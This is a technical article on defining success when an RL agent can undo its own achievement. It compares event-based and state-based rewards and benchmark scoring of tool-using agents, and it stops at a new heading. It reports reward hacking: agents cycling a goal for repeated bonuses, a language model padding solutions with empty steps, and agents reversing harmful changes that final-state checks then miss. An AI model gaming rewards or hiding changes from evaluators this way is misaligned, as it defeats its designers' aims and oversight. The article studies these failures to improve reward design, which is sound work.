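# Rewarding reversible achievements: defining success when an outcome can be undone within an episode

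## Goals that can be undone and two ways to count success

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards. A designer writes the rule for giving rewards, and the agent learns whatever behaviour gets the most reward. This can go wrong when the agent can undo the result the designer wanted. For example, a robot that has put a cup on a shelf can take it down and put it up again in the same run of its task. A rule that rewards the act of putting the cup up may then reward the robot several times for one cup, or for a cup that is no longer on the shelf when the run ends. A rule that rewards the robot for the cup being on the shelf avoids this, but gives the robot other incentives, such as guarding the shelf against someone who wants the cup.

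The textbook example is a vacuum-cleaning agent that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If its designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, a rational agent can raise its score by repeatedly dumping the dirt back onto the floor and cleaning it up again. Russell and Norvig prefer to award one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with deductions for electricity use and noise. In general, they advise basing the measure on "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than on how one thinks the agent should behave.

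Russell and Norvig (1995) tell the story slightly differently in a footnote to the first edition, where the agent brings in a fresh load of dirt every morning so that it has something to clean. They explain that someone might choose such a bad measure because weighing the dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is. This is probably a common reason for rewarding each event. Trained agents have found loopholes of this sort too. A boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* hit the same targets repeatedly and outscored human players by 20 percent on average.

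### Agents, episodes and returns

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018). The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the situation, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for how likely it is to choose each action in each state.

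For the robot with the cup, the state has to record at least whether the cup is on the shelf. The robot can place the cup, remove it, or wait. Placing or removing the cup takes one step.

An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to the end. The environment then resets, so the next episode doesn't depend on how the last one ended. For example, a cup left on the shelf in one episode doesn't help the robot in the next. The sequence of states and actions in an episode is its trajectory. Logicians look at the sequence of true statements along it and call this a "trace".

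What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives two interpretations of a discount factor of 0.9. Either the agent prefers earlier rewards, or it has a 0.1 chance of leaving the game at each step and so may miss later ones.

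Discounting matters here because it is one of the few things that make an agent hurry. Sutton and Barto have an exercise about a robot in a maze that earns +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. The robot doesn't improve however long it trains, probably because a slow escape earns as much as a fast one. Similarly, if a designer rewards the robot for placing the cup but doesn't discount the reward, the robot has no more reason to place it at step 1 than at step 10.

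In Sutton and Barto's framework, the state must also include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future (the Markov property). The cup's present position is enough to predict where the cup will be after the next action, but it doesn't show whether the robot has placed the cup before. A designer who wants to reward only the first placement therefore needs information that this state leaves out.

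### When the episode ends

An agent can undo its own success only if the episode continues afterwards. A maze run ends when the agent escapes, and a chess game ends with checkmate, so the agent cannot undo either result. Other episodes run until a time limit, whatever the agent has achieved by then.

Gymnasium, a library of training environments maintained by the Farama Foundation, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. The foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that an episode terminates when it reaches a condition that belongs to the task, such as the goal, and is truncated when a limit from outside the task cuts it short. The difference affects learning because most algorithms update their estimates by adding a guess at the rewards still to come. The correct guess is zero after termination but usually not after truncation, since the task would have gone on.

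A fixed step limit may or may not count as termination. If the limit is part of the task, the Farama Foundation counts reaching it as termination, and the state must then include the time remaining. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo and colleagues also recommend including the remaining time in the agent's inputs for such tasks. For tasks without a limit of their own, they recommend that the algorithm keep estimating future reward past the cut-off. They report that both changes significantly improve performance.

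Whether the time limit is part of the task affects the definition of success as well as the learning algorithm. "The cup is on the shelf at the end" is a sensible criterion only if the end matters to the task, for example because the robot's shift is over. If the limit only keeps training runs short, the last state shows where the cup happened to be when the run was cut off. The robot in this example therefore has exactly ten steps, the limit is part of the task, and the robot can see which step it is on.

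An agent can undo a success only if it has time left in the episode and an action that reverses the outcome. Russell and Norvig's formal version of the vacuum world has no such action, since the agent can only move left, move right or suck, and clean squares stay clean. The dirt-dumping robot needs a richer set of actions, which real robots generally have. Where the actions cannot change, the designer can still remove the leftover time by ending the episode at the first success.

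### The state and the event

A goal condition $g$ is a statement that is true or false in each state. Here $g$ is "the cup is on the shelf". Its truth value after step $t$ is $g_t$. The cup starts somewhere else, so $g_0$ is false.

State-based success depends on whether $g$ is true in one or more states chosen by the designer, such as the last one. Event-based success depends on $g$ changing from false to true, which happens at step $t$ if $g_{t-1}$ is false and $g_t$ is true. Later steps cannot undo this event, even if they make $g$ false again.

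Success can be measured by events, such as dirt collected, or by states, such as clean squares per time step. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto give examples of both without remarking on the difference. Their pick-and-place robot might receive a reward of +1 for each object it picks up and places, which rewards events. Their pole-balancing agent can receive +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen, which rewards a state. The pick-and-place rule works as long as new objects keep coming and the arm cannot reach the ones it has already placed. If it can reach them, the robot can earn reward repeatedly for moving the same objects, just as the vacuum cleaner with the full bag can for collecting the same dirt.

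Putting the cup on the shelf is the designer's actual goal, so Sutton and Barto's warning against rewarding subgoals doesn't apply here. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and might learn to capture them even if it loses the game. The designer still has to decide when to check the shelf and how often to give the reward.

The two definitions also require different behavior when the cup is already on the shelf at the start. A robot judged by the last state can wait, but one judged by the event has to take the cup down first, because $g$ cannot become true while it is already true. Similarly, the agent that carries in dirt every morning makes a clean floor dirty so that it can clean it again.

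Rewarding the state also has risks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might disable its own vision to avoid finding any, or cover them with something it can't see through. Russell and Norvig insist on scoring the environment rather than the agent's opinion of it to prevent this kind of self-deception, but a working robot's reward usually has to come from a sensor.

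People who program agents by writing goals into them directly make a similar distinction, but their terms are easy to confuse with the ones used here. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) divides goals into those about states ("goals-to-be") and those about actions ("goals-to-do"). Goals about states include achievement goals, which concern a single state, and maintenance goals, which concern many. An achievement goal is fulfilled if the run contains a state in which the condition holds, so a robot that puts the cup on the shelf and promptly takes it down has fulfilled a goal that the paper calls state-based. In the terms used here, if $g$ is false at the start, this is event-based success, counted once. Event-based success also differs from a goal about actions, because $g$ becomes true even if a person puts the cup on the shelf.

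Sometimes something outside the agent undoes the outcome. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, discuss a software assistant that has to book a meeting. The user wants the meeting to get into everyone's calendar and stay there, but calendars change, so an achievement goal alone is not enough. If a key participant drops out, the assistant should negotiate a new time. They call this "achieve then maintain". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between transient goals, which guide an agent toward a target, and invariant goals, which are constraints it must satisfy continuously. Invariant goals prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress. The cup example seems to need both, a transient goal until the cup is on the shelf and an invariant one from then on.

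*Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) argues that achieving and maintaining do not differ in kind. Any physical goal state has to last at least long enough for a sensor to detect it, so an achievement goal is a maintenance goal with a short duration. This seems right about duration, and the designer can use it to define a dwell time, the number of consecutive steps for which $g$ must hold before success is granted. It leaves open whether a later reversal cancels the success. For example, a robot can keep the cup up for three steps, pass a three-step test, and take it down at the fourth.

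### Four ways to spend ten steps

Four trajectories are enough to distinguish the definitions. In HOLD, the robot places the cup at step 1 and leaves it there. In UNDO, it places the cup at step 1 and permanently removes it at step 2. In CYCLE, it places the cup on every odd step and removes it on every even step. In LATE, it waits until step 10 to place the cup.

| Trajectory | $g$ is true after steps | Number of steps with $g$ true | Times $g$ turns true | $g$ after step 10 |
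|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 1 to 10 | 10 | 1 | true |
| UNDO | 1 | 1 | 1 | false |
| CYCLE | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 5 | false |
| LATE | 10 | 1 | 1 | true |

(If the episode ended at the first placement, HOLD, UNDO and CYCLE would all be the same one-step trajectory.)

CYCLE is the cleaning robot example again. An agent can also have a motive for UNDO, even though the robot gains nothing obvious by taking the cup down and never putting it back. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end, falls and breaks. The agent also loses reward for leaving the world different from how it would have been had the agent done nothing, so it takes the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward for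 every state in which the vase is intact, or off the belt, would remove this incentive.

The trajectories also differ in the information the robot needs. The cup's position is enough for HOLD and CYCLE. The rule "if the cup is off, place it; if it is on, wait" produces HOLD, and changing "wait" to "remove it" produces CYCLE. No fixed rule based only on the cup's position can produce UNDO or LATE, because the robot must place the cup at one step and leave it off at another while the cup is in the same position. For these two, the robot needs the step number or a memory.

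Which of the four count as successes depends on the definition. If the last state decides, HOLD and LATE succeed and the other two fail. If the event decides, all four succeed, and CYCLE does so five times. If a designer instead counts the states in which $g$ is true, HOLD ranks first, CYCLE second, and UNDO and LATE tie for last, although LATE ends with the cup on the shelf and CYCLE doesn't. Russell and Norvig describe a similar problem with cleaning a floor. An agent that does a mediocre job all day can have the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, and they leave it to the reader to say which is better.

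HOLD succeeds by every measure. Whether the others succeed depends on why the cup needs to be on the shelf. If someone collects it after the robot's ten steps are over, LATE is as good as HOLD, but if someone might want it at any moment, LATE fails at nine of the ten steps. If the shelf is a scale and the robot only has to get the cup weighed, UNDO is a complete success. An engineer testing how the gripper wears would want CYCLE and would count all five placements.

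## Choosing the definition of success a task needs

The scale, the gripper test and the person who might want the cup at any moment each need a different definition of success. The designer can choose from six main definitions, and a program can check each one from a record of whether $g$ was true after each step. This table uses three for both the dwell time and the required number of placements, but the designer could pick other numbers.

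| Definition | Requirement | HOLD | UNDO | CYCLE | LATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True at some time | $g$ is true after at least one step | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| True at the end | $g$ is true after step 10 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| True from first achievement onward | $g$ becomes true and never becomes false again | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| True for a dwell time | $g$ is true after three steps in a row | pass | fail | fail | fail |
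| True throughout | $g$ is true after every step from 1 to 10 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Achieved a required number of times | $g$ changes from false to true at least three times | fail | fail | pass | fail |

HOLD fails only the last definition, which is for tasks like the gripper test. CYCLE passes it with five placements, so a designer who wants exactly three must also set an upper limit.

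Some definitions agree on these four trajectories but differ on others. Suppose the robot puts the cup on the shelf crookedly at step 1, takes it down at step 2, and puts it back straight at step 3 and leaves it there. The robot succeeds if the cup only has to be on the shelf at the end, but fails if the cup has to stay there from the first placement onward. Failing the robot for correcting its own mistake seems too harsh for a cup, though it might be right for a safety barrier.

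"True throughout" is mostly useful when $g$ already holds at the start and has to stay true. A robot that places the cup at step 2 and leaves it there meets the dwell time but fails "true throughout" because $g$ is false for one step. A dwell time helps when $g$ can be true for a moment by accident, for example when the cup balances on the edge of the shelf before it falls. To stop the robot from taking the cup down afterwards, the designer can require $g$ to hold for the last three steps, but then a robot that places the cup at step 9 fails.

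### What the result is for

The choice depends mainly on whether the task's value comes from a lasting result or from something having happened. A stocked shelf is valuable because the goods are there when customers come, so it needs a definition that checks the state at the end or over a period. For a warning message, "true at some time" is enough, because the message has served its purpose once someone reads it, even if the sender later deletes the copy in the outbox. Some tasks leave no lasting result. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of AI agents that work together on office tasks, includes approval tasks designed to change nothing in the service's records, so the scorer compares the agent's decision with the correct one.

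When an occurrence leaves a record, the designer can treat the occurrence as a state. For example, "the outbox contains the message" stays true after the agent sends the message, unless someone deletes the copy. This works well as long as the agent cannot edit the record.

The designer also has to decide whether repetition is good, bad or irrelevant. An invoice is marked "paid" whether the agent has paid it once or twice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Approved Actions* that an agent can pay twice by accident if the response to its first payment request never arrives and a retry pays again. For payments, the designer should therefore count how many were made and require exactly one.

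The task designer then has to decide what counts as an occurrence. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, distinguishes between a request, the lasting change it makes on the remote service, and the business result the task needs, such as a reconciled account balance. For example, retrying a payment always adds a request, but it adds a second payment only if the first one went through.

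Other people may have a right to undo the result. If a customer buys the cup at step 8, the shelf is empty at the end even though the robot did its job. Under "true at the end", that episode counts as a failure, and a robot trained on this definition might learn to keep customers away from the shelf. The designer can avoid this by rewarding the placement, or by changing $g$ to "the cup is on the shelf or a customer has taken it". With the changed condition, the robot still fails if it takes the cup down itself.

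In other tasks, the agent should be held responsible for what other people do. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a phone company's support line. The agent has six tools for changing the company's records, and the simulated customer has 15 for changing the phone. The agent succeeds only if the final state passes tests such as "the service is connected". This is reasonable because the agent's job is to guide the customer, so if the customer turns airplane mode back on, the agent still has a problem to solve.

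Finally, the designer has to decide when the agent's responsibility ends. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* discusses an aircraft operator who wants an aircraft kept fit to fly. A mechanic who promises one repair has kept the promise once the aircraft works, but a company that promises to keep it fit must deal with every new fault. If the robot's responsibility ends at delivery, the designer can end the episode at the first success, or after a short dwell time if the cup might fall. If the responsibility ends with the robot's shift, "true at the end" fits. If it continues beyond the episode, the designer should judge success over the whole period.

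### Achievement and maintenance goals

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to do before anyone builds it, have names for several of these goals. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde reviews research that starts from the objectives a system should achieve. KAOS, a method from this field, sorts goals into four patterns, shown here with examples for the robot. An Achieve goal requires a property to hold eventually ("the cup gets onto the shelf"), and a Cease goal requires a property to stop holding eventually ("the cup leaves the sink"). A Maintain goal requires a property to hold always ("the cup stays on the shelf"), and an Avoid goal requires a property never to hold ("the cup never touches the floor").

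All four trajectories satisfy the Achieve goal. None satisfies the Maintain goal if it applies from the start, because the cup starts somewhere else. The designer can instead require the cup to stay on the shelf once it is there. HOLD and LATE satisfy this conditional Maintain goal, but so would a robot that never touches the cup. Adding the Achieve goal rules out that robot, and the two goals together mean the same as "true from first achievement onward".

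An instruction can combine the two patterns while the success test covers only one. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, maintain contact with it, and push it to a goal location. With rewards from Eureka, an earlier system that writes reward code automatically, the humanoid learned to throw the package. A throw can pass the benchmark's success test, which checks whether the humanoid achieved the goal but not how. A vision-language model scored videos of this behavior at only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the instruction.

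Agent programmers make a similar distinction between achievement and maintenance goals, although Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk say that much of the literature covers only achievement goals. Maintenance goals can be reactive or proactive. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) explains the difference with a Mars robot that has to keep its fuel above a threshold. With a reactive goal, the robot refuels whenever the fuel has dropped below the threshold, while with a proactive goal it avoids situations in which this would happen.

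A reactive goal allows periods when the cup is off the shelf. If someone knocks the cup off and the robot puts it back, the episode passes "true at the end" but fails "true from first achievement onward". However, a reactive goal alone doesn't stop the robot from removing the cup itself. In CYCLE, the robot puts the cup back after every removal except the last, when it has no time left. A designer who wants the robot to repair other people's disturbances without creating its own also needs a condition on the robot's actions.

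A robot that drops its goal at the first success won't put the cup back. Agent programmers use the term "commitment strategy" for the rule that determines when to drop a goal. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, uses this idea to define how programs run in their language GOAL.

### Final-state checks for language-model agents

Researchers who test language-model agents must choose between the same definitions. In these tests, a language model handles a request by calling tools, which are functions that read or change data. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks and a rule for scoring them.

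*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses "true at the end". Its 165 customer-service tasks are set in an online shop and an airline, and another language model plays the customer. After the conversation, the scorer compares the database with the only outcome the task allows and searches the agent's messages for required information. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle. The final database must contain that return and no other change, and the agent's messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The agent can look things up in any order.

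Several later benchmarks vary the comparison. AppWorld, whose agents write programs to operate nine apps, tests the state for both task completion and unintended changes, according to a survey table in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the final state with the initial state. Each task lists which records the agent should add, delete or update, and how many. No other changes are allowed, except in fields the designers chose to ignore, such as timestamps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct one in 507 business cases and allows the agent to recover from failed calls.

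These checks catch errors that someone reading the conversation would miss. *OfficePrism* (2026) describes a run in which everything the user could see looked correct, including the agent's report of success, but a stored field had the wrong type. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in 2,160 airline and retail episodes from τ²-bench. A language model that judged the transcripts passed 92.3 percent of the episodes that failed the benchmark's own scoring. Two people labeled a sample of 120 episodes and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it should not have. The benchmark's scoring failed all 11, but the language model passed every one, and the strongest judge in the study passed six.

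A final-state check misses harm that the agent does and then reverses. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong reservation, notices the mistake, and restores the reservation exactly. The start and end states are identical, just as they are for UNDO, CYCLE and a robot that never moves. But the customer may have received a cancellation notice before the reservation was restored. The 11 forbidden changes in Im's sample all left a difference in the final database, so they don't show how often agents do harm and reverse it.

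The size of this gap depends on what the agent can undo and what the database records. In the benchmark from *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), no tool restores an earlier state, so the agent cannot hide a wrong change by reversing it. In the τ-bench shop, customers can cancel or modify a pending order only once. The check can detect a repeated action if each occurrence adds its own row, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* lists duplicate support tickets among the errors to look for. The check cannot detect a second payment if the database records only the status "paid".

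Final-state checks also miss skipped steps. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full reward for a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a reservation without looking up its details. Researchers call such a change a near miss if the episode passes anyway. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, in episodes that passed, near misses made up 25.4 percent of a standard agent's airline changes and 47.6 percent of its retail changes.

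The scorer also has to read the state the agent left. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a case where the scorer read the wrong state. A benchmark's scoring function reset the database and ran the reference solution to find the correct outcome, but never restored the agent's version. The benchmark's own software used the score the function returned, which was correct. The researchers' software read the database again afterwards, when it still held the reference solution, so an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

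### Milestones and other checks along the way

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) checks what happens during the episode. It defines milestones, which are events that must happen, and their required order. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and then call the sending tool with the right details. The message database must then contain the message.

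The scorer has a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. It assigns each milestone to a turn, in the required order, so that the average match is as high as possible:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, s_i)$$

Here $m$ is the number of milestones, $s_i$ is the snapshot assigned to milestone $v_i$, and $\text{sim}$ measures how well the two match, from 0 to 1. The designers can also define minefields, which are events that must not happen. If the agent triggers one, the whole score is zero.

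A minefield catches a forbidden action even if the agent reverses its effect, as long as the designer anticipated the action. But a milestone can miss that a result was later lost, because it can match any turn that fits the order. If an agent sets the right reminder and then changes it to the wrong time, the earlier turn still matches. For the same reason, all four cup trajectories would satisfy the milestone "the cup is on the shelf".

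This tolerance is sometimes useful. An agent that switches cellular service off again after sending the message has arguably tidied up after itself. The milestones allow this, whereas a final-state check allows it only if the correct final database has the service off. When later changes matter, designers can use another ToolSandbox check, which tests whether a database changed between two milestones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that milestones are hard to write because they require deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision.

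Averaging causes another problem when researchers convert the score to pass or fail. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox run as a success if it scores above 0.55. A run that perfectly matches three of four milestones scores at least 0.75, so it passes even if the fourth is the result the user wanted.

Barres and colleagues offer checks of both kinds. Action matching tests whether every tool call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the conversation, and status assertions test conditions in the final state. Suppose the phone is in airplane mode and the reference solution is to toggle it once. A customer who toggles it twice is back in airplane mode. Action matching passes this run, but a final test for connected service fails it. The phone-support tasks use only the final tests, which seems right because the customer needs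 a working phone.

Checking the state more often makes both kinds of error harder to miss. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* explains that in the multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v4, another tool-use benchmark, the state and the responses have to pass at every turn. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* takes a snapshot after each subtask and, if one fails, counts all later ones as failures too. An agent can still make a change and reverse it between two snapshots.

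To detect that an outcome was undone during an episode, the scorer needs a record of every change. Zhang and colleagues distinguish records of each write from state differences, which contain only the net change. If an agent marks an invoice as paid, then as pending, then as paid again, the record contains three writes but the state difference contains one change.

Im tested a very simple check of this kind. It fails an episode if the agent made a write when the task required none, or made none when the task required one. The check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model, and it would have caught them even if the agent had reversed them. But it ignores what the agent wrote, and when a task requires a write, it passes an agent that undoes its own work. Its results matched the human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 76.6 percent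 of episodes, compared with 81.8 percent for the benchmark's own scoring.

The record also has to distinguish changes the agent requested from changes that took effect. In one run from *AgentEval* (2026), the environment refused a forbidden request, so the database stayed the same. A scorer that counted the request as a write would penalize the agent for a change that never happened. *DENSE* (2026) has a language model read the whole run and then label every action, taking into account whether later events undid it. This could catch a result that the agent later lost, but it relies on the model's judgment.

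Even with a complete record, evaluators still have to decide how to score a mistake that the agent corrects. Im's two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in 65 percent of the 120 episodes. They then adopted the rule that an episode complies if its final state does, even if the agent corrected mistakes along the way. Agreement rose to only 74 percent. The rule makes sense for a wrong delivery address that the agent fixes before anyone uses it, but less so for a message to the wrong person, who may have read it before the agent deleted it.

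## How reward is counted twice and when undoing pays

A success test is applied once, to the finished episode, but a training reward is added up over the episode's steps. The total can be highest for an episode that would fail the designer's test. In the cup example, whether this happens depends on what the designer rewards, how large the rewards are, and how quickly the robot can put the cup back after taking it down.

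### Returns for the four trajectories

The designer can give a bonus $b$ for each placement, a reward $r$ for each step that ends with the cup on the shelf, or both. The last column of this table uses these symbols, with no discounting yet.

| Trajectory | 1 per placement | 1 per step on the shelf | $b$ per placement plus $r$ per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 1 | 10 | $b + 10r$ |
| UNDO | 1 | 1 | $b + r$ |
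| CYCLE | 5 | 5 | $5b + 5r$ |
| LATE | 1 | 1 | $b + r$ |

If the designer rewards each placement, CYCLE earns five times as much as HOLD. No other behavior earns more in ten steps, because the robot needs at least one step to remove the cup between placements. An agent that learns this task perfectly will therefore cycle. UNDO earns as much as HOLD, so even a robot with only enough battery for one placement would have no reason to leave the cup on the shelf.

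If the designer rewards each step the cup spends on the shelf, HOLD earns the most and every removal lowers the robot's total reward. HOLD is rewarded ten times for a single placement, but this is harmless because the robot gets all ten rewards only by leaving the cup where the designer wants it. The rule also favors early placement, even without discounting, since placing the cup at step 10 earns only 1.

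### When a bonus makes undoing pay

A designer might want to combine the two, with a large bonus to mark success clearly and a smaller reward per step so that the robot leaves the cup alone. Whether the per-step reward is enough depends on how long the interruption lasts.

Suppose the cup is on the shelf and the robot takes it down and puts it back, so that the goal condition is false after $m$ steps. The robot loses $m$ payments of $r$ and gains one bonus of $b$. The step on which the cup returns pays $r$ in either case. Compared with waiting, one do-undo cycle therefore gains

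$$b - m r$$

and undoing pays when $b > m r$. The time the cup spends on the shelf between removals doesn't appear in this formula. A robot that profits from one cycle should therefore start the next one immediately, as long as it has enough steps left to finish it.

In the example, removing the cup and putting it back leaves the shelf empty after one step, so $m = 1$ and cycling earns more than holding when $b > r$. In the table, CYCLE's $5b + 5r$ is larger than HOLD's $b + 10r$ only when $b > 1.25r$, because CYCLE removes the cup at step 10, which loses $r$ and leaves no time to earn another bonus. The robot can see which step it is on, so it would learn to skip that removal. It would then earn $5b + 6r$, which is larger than $b + 10r$ exactly when $b > r$.

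This improved version of CYCLE ends with the cup on the shelf, so it passes "true at the end" even though the robot took the cup down four times to collect extra bonuses. With $b = 10$ and $r = 1$, it earns 56, while HOLD earns 20. If the shelf stayed empty for three steps each time the robot took the cup down, the robot could still place the cup three times and earn 34.

A bonus no larger than $r$ is safe for any cycle, since $m$ is at least 1. A larger bonus is safe only if the designer knows the shortest time in which the robot could restore the result, and this time may shrink as the robot learns. For example, with $b = 5$ and $r = 1$, a clumsy robot that leaves the shelf empty for eight steps loses 3 by cycling, so a designer who watched only the early training would see it leave the cup alone. Once the robot has learned to put the cup back after two steps, it gains 3 per cycle.

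If the designer also penalizes the energy used in each movement, the bonus must exceed $mr$ plus the penalties for removing the cup and placing it again for undoing to increase total reward. The risk of dropping and breaking the cup raises this threshold further, because the robot would lose all the reward it would have received for the rest of the episode.

### What discounting changes

Now suppose that the episode has no time limit and that the designer pays 1 per placement. If the first placement happens now, a robot that then leaves the cup alone has a return of 1. A robot that repeats the placement every $k$ steps has a return of

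$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

This is larger than 1 for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so discounting limits the gain from repetition but never removes it. The size of the gain varies a lot:

| Steps between placements | Return with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Return with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.26 | 50.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.46 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 2.53 |

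In the ten-step episode with $\gamma = 0.9$, CYCLE earns 3.43 instead of 5, while HOLD still earns 1.

Discounting also raises the threshold for the combined reward, because the robot loses the payments for the empty shelf first and receives the bonus afterwards. Undoing pays when

$$\gamma^m b > r\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{m-1})$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, undoing the achievement increases the return only if the bonus exceeds $1.11r$ for an interruption of one step, $3.72r$ for three steps and $18.7r$ for ten. Without discounting, the thresholds are $r$, $3r$ and $10r$. Discounting therefore discourages slow cycles but makes little difference to fast ones, which an agent has the most incentive to find.

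### Paying again for the same event

Researchers have reported repeated collection in settings from video games to mathematics problems, and the cases have three main causes. The rule may pay again for the same event, it may pay for progress without charging for lost ground, or the environment may refill the source of the reward. (The agent that put the vase back on the conveyor belt had a different motive, since it was avoiding a penalty.)

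CYCLE is one example of rewarding the same event again, and robot soccer provides another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes an agent that gets extra reward for making contact with the ball and might learn to touch and release it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports an actual case, in which a soccer robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. In the terms used here, the goal condition is "the robot is touching the ball" and the interruption is very short. The robot gets no reward for keeping contact, so any positive bonus for making contact makes the cycle worthwhile.

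A designer can also end up with such a rule without writing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a small grid world in which an agent has 100 steps to water all the tomatoes. The agent waters a tomato by visiting its square, and it receives the true reward only for the first visit. One of the methods tested had no access to this reward and had to learn a reward function from comparisons between pairs of episodes, which a simulated judge labeled according to the true reward.

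After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward function rewarded the agent whenever it entered a tomato square. The agent then looped at a single tomato and left the others dry. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that in many of the comparisons, the judge had preferred the episode in which the agent visited more of the tomato squares. That evidence fits both the true rule and a rule that rewards every entry. The two rules give different results only when an episode contains many repeat visits, and the agent had little reason to make those until the learned function rewarded them. Later comparisons can correct the mistake, which may be why the method's performance repeatedly fell and recovered as it collected more of them.

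The tomato agent repeats the entry, which the learned reward wrongly counts as the achievement. It doesn't undo anything, since a watered tomato stays watered. This problem is wider than the one with the cup, because a designer who has made sure the agent cannot reverse the result may still reward an event that can happen again.

### Language models that add steps

Language models can repeat a rewarded event even more easily, because a model can always write another step. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, to solve mathematics problems. It received a reward for a correct final answer and, in some runs, another for each reasoning step. The step rewards came from a process reward model, a second model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the solution is correct so far.

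With step rewards, the model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. Gao and colleagues show one solution that begins with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Much later steps were just a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but they still added to the total. The total reached 146.42, while a correct final answer was worth 5.

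In the cup formula, $m$ is zero here because the model loses nothing by adding a step. Any positive reward therefore makes another step worthwhile. Even a process reward model that rates a nonsense step as probably wrong still gives it a positive score, and so encourages it. A penalty for each step helps only if it is larger than the step's reward. When Gao and colleagues added meaningless steps to correct solutions, the longer versions still scored higher under the constant per-step penalty they tested.

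The repetition also made the model worse at mathematics. Before training, it solved 24.90 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard test, when it always chose its most likely next word. Training with only the reward for correct answers raised this to 30.58 percent. With the step rewards added, accuracy was 11.16 percent after one pass through the training data and fell further after that. Gao and colleagues avoided the collapse by limiting the sum of the step rewards.

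They tested the effect only on fairly small models, but later surveys describe similar behavior more widely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports studies in which some models added many correct but unnecessary steps and others used extremely few, in both cases without getting more answers right. One would expect both results from summing step rewards, because the total is higher for longer solutions when a typical extra step adds to it and for shorter ones when an extra step lowers it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists meaningless repetition among the common ways reasoning models earn reward that their designers didn't intend.

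### Paying for progress but not charging for lost ground

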